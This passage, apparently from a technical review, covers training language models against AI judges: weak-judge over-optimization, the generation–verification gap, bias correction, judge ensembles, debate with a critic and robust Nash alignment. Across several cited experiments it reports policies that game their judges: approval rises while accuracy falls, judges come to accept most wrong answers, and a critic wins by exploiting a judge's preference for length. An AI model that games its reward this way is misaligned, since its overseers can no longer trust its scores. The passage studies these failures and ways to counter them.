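| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Better judges limited the damage, but none of the 12 pairings of policy and judge raised average accuracy by more than four points at any stage. When correct labels were the reward, the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller policy had no detectable gain even with correct labels, so the table is not evidence that a better reward would have improved it. But the results do show that optimizing for a weak judge's approval can make a policy lose skills it already has.

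The judge's lead over the policy was a poor predictor of how quickly training failed. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7B judge had over the larger policy, yet the smaller policy reached Wang's main threshold for fooling the judge 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of its lead. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The training also had no KL penalty, which could have slowed the decline.

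Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came closer to testing a weak judge with a strong model. They trained a policy in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and reached 72.6%, surpassing its judge. With further training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

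This pattern is called over-optimization. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces its study in language models to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found in 2023 that optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as measured by a better one. A weak judge can therefore be useful for a while, but it is hard to know when to stop optimizing against it. Kenton and colleagues could locate the peak because they had correct answers for evaluation, but developers lack these on the tasks where they most need a judge.

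### When is judging easier than answering?

A judge does not have to be as capable as the policy, because recognizing a good answer can be easier than writing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation–verification gap. Suppose u(y) is the true quality of a response and the judge gives it a weight w(y), for example 1 if it accepts the response and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average quality after reweighting the policy's responses minus the average quality before:

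gap = E[ w u ] / E[ w ] − E[ u ] = Cov(w, u) / E[ w ],

with all averages over the policy's own responses. The gap is positive exactly when the judge's weights correlate positively with quality. Soft policy iteration is the case w = exp(r_t/η). In the example of convincing mistakes this correlation is negative, and the first round lowers accuracy by 13 points.

A policy can improve even if the judge's verdicts correlate only modestly with correctness. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Then 33% of the accepted answers are correct. If the policy learns to produce answers like these and the judge's acceptance rates stay the same, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 50% in the next round and 67% in the one after that.

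Zhou's data show that those rates may change with training. Before training, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. If 20% of answers were correct, keeping only the accepted ones would raise accuracy to 27%. After training, in one run, the judge still accepted 96% of correct answers but also accepted 91% of wrong ones, so the same filtering would raise accuracy from 20% to only 21%.

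Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which have no instruction training, by sampling 128 responses per question. For the same policy, a larger judge gave a larger gap. The gap shrank when the same judge assessed a more capable policy, because that policy's errors were harder to spot. A smaller model judging a larger one did not always give a positive gap.

The gap also depends on the task. On factual questions from Natural Questions, it was below one percentage point for all the Qwen-2 models tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't verify it. Checking a completed sudoku is easy in principle, but a particular judge may still be unable to do it. Among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest benefited from filtering answers by its own judgement. It solved 9% of small puzzles, and filtering added 17 points.

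The gap also closes with training. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered answers to GSM8K, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The chance that at least one of many samples was correct also fell, possibly because the models could not recognize rare correct answers. These results are consistent with the early plateaus in self-rewarding experiments.

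### Checking answers and collecting new labels

The most direct remedy is to check the answer without a judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training with an answer checker reached 77.3%, compared with 72.6% when training with the weak judge. Programs can run tests on code and compare final answers in mathematics, but these checks can't establish whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old. A final-answer check also passes a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

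For other tasks, developers can collect human comparisons of the new policy's responses and retrain the judge on them, as the team at Meta did with its reward model. Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to use a few of them to correct a large number of cheap verdicts. If a judge accepts a known share of correct and of wrong answers, its overall approval rate reveals the true accuracy:

accuracy = (approval − wrong accepted) / (correct accepted − wrong accepted).

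*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this kind of correction reduces bias if the labelled set is large enough. But the labelled outputs have to come from the policy being evaluated. If we apply the rates Zhou measured before training to the 94% approval rate after training, the formula gives an accuracy of 92%, when the true figure is 20%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise finds that a judge's bias differs between models, and that using the same correction for different models can exaggerate the differences between them.

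*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation and all scores are pass or fail, no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies. With unlimited verdicts, the best correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. For a judge this weak, ρ² is at most 1/2, so the correction can at most halve the variance.

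They also show that a weak judge can rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the answer key. One model is right on those questions and on half of the others, so its true accuracy is 90%. Another is right on everything. The key gives the first model 90% and the perfect model 80%, because it marks a model wrong whenever the model correctly disagrees with the judge. Even a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can misstate a model's score by 15 points in either direction.

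These results are about evaluation rather than training, but they apply to any attempt to check a judge between rounds. Once the policy is stronger than its judge, the judge's verdicts can replace at most half of the human labels the developer would otherwise need.

### Combining judges

Averaging several judges reduces random errors if those errors are independent. Three such judges, each right 70% of the time, would reach 78% by majority vote. But real judges often make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), increasing a jury from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Using different models works better. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that even two different judge models reduced bias in rating sentiment and toxicity, and that going beyond three added little.

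Combining different checks by the same model can also help. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 1.5B check its own answers both by labelling them correct or incorrect and by scoring them with a written justification. The gap was 5.3 points with the labels, 2.8 with the scores and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both checks.

These tests used fixed answers, but during training the policy can find errors that all the judges share. Zhou required approval from all three of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge, and in one run they still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. When Zhou used their joint approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge outside the ensemble also accepted more of the wrong answers.

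Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge is similarly unhelpful. In a test of ranking methods with a Llama judge, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that choosing comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top items identified from 50% to only 51%. Modelling the judge's bias raised it to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues used self-play to help the judge rather than to produce rival answers. One copy of the policy writes a solution, and another writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and decides whether the solution is correct. The solution's writer receives a reward of r, the share of the judge's votes for the solution, and the critic receives 1 − r, so the game is constant-sum, like the preference game.

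Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between the plain judge and the answer checker. More importantly, it stayed near the peak, and the judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer. A weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but adding a rebuttal to the critique offset this.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and won on almost all problems because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room for detailed explanation. Debate still depends on noticing and correcting the judge's biases. The experiments also cover only mathematics.

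### Preparing for the worst plausible judge

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, build the possibility of a wrong judge into the game. Around the judge's preference function they define a set 𝒫 of alternatives whose total KL divergence from it is at most ρ. The policy then solves

max_π min_π′ min_{P ∈ 𝒫} J(π, π′; P),

where J is the payoff of the regularized game. The opponent chooses both a rival policy and the least favorable preferences in the set. Leaving aside the KL penalties, the value of this game is a lower bound on the policy's true win rate if the true preferences lie in 𝒫.

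The method suits preferences that are close to a tie, where a little noise could change the winner. In games with three responses, Ahmed and colleagues made one of the three margins very small. When the evaluation used the same ρ as training, their policy had a better worst-case result than an ordinary Nash policy on all 60 prompts, by 1.6 to 4.9 points. But when ρ was too large for the actual uncertainty, the policy could do worse. The one trained with ρ = 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary policy when the actual uncertainty was 0.1 or less.

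They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize posts. Three judges not used in training preferred its summaries to those of a Nash-MD model in five of six comparisons, with win rates of 58% to 73%, and the sixth was a tie. According to the paper, none of its experiments verify the theoretical guarantee. That guarantee applies to a finite list of responses, and it includes an error term of at least ρ/(4τ) unless a further condition holds. With ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, which are among the settings used in the three-response games, this term is at least 1, as large as the whole range of win rates.

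Large biases are harder to guard against. In the example of convincing mistakes, the judge prefers the wrong answer 60% of the time. Without the KL penalties, the ordinary equilibrium always gives the wrong answer and never wins against a correct one. With ρ = 0.2, the set includes preferences for the wrong answer from about 29% to 88%. The robust policy gives the wrong answer 64% of the time and appears to guarantee a win rate of 36%. But the experts never prefer the wrong answer, and a preference of 0% lies outside the set. By their measure, the policy wins only 18% of comparisons with a correct answer. Including the experts' preference requires ρ = 0.92, and the set then contains every possible preference. The robust policy then gives each answer half the time, because the set doesn't indicate which way the judge is wrong.
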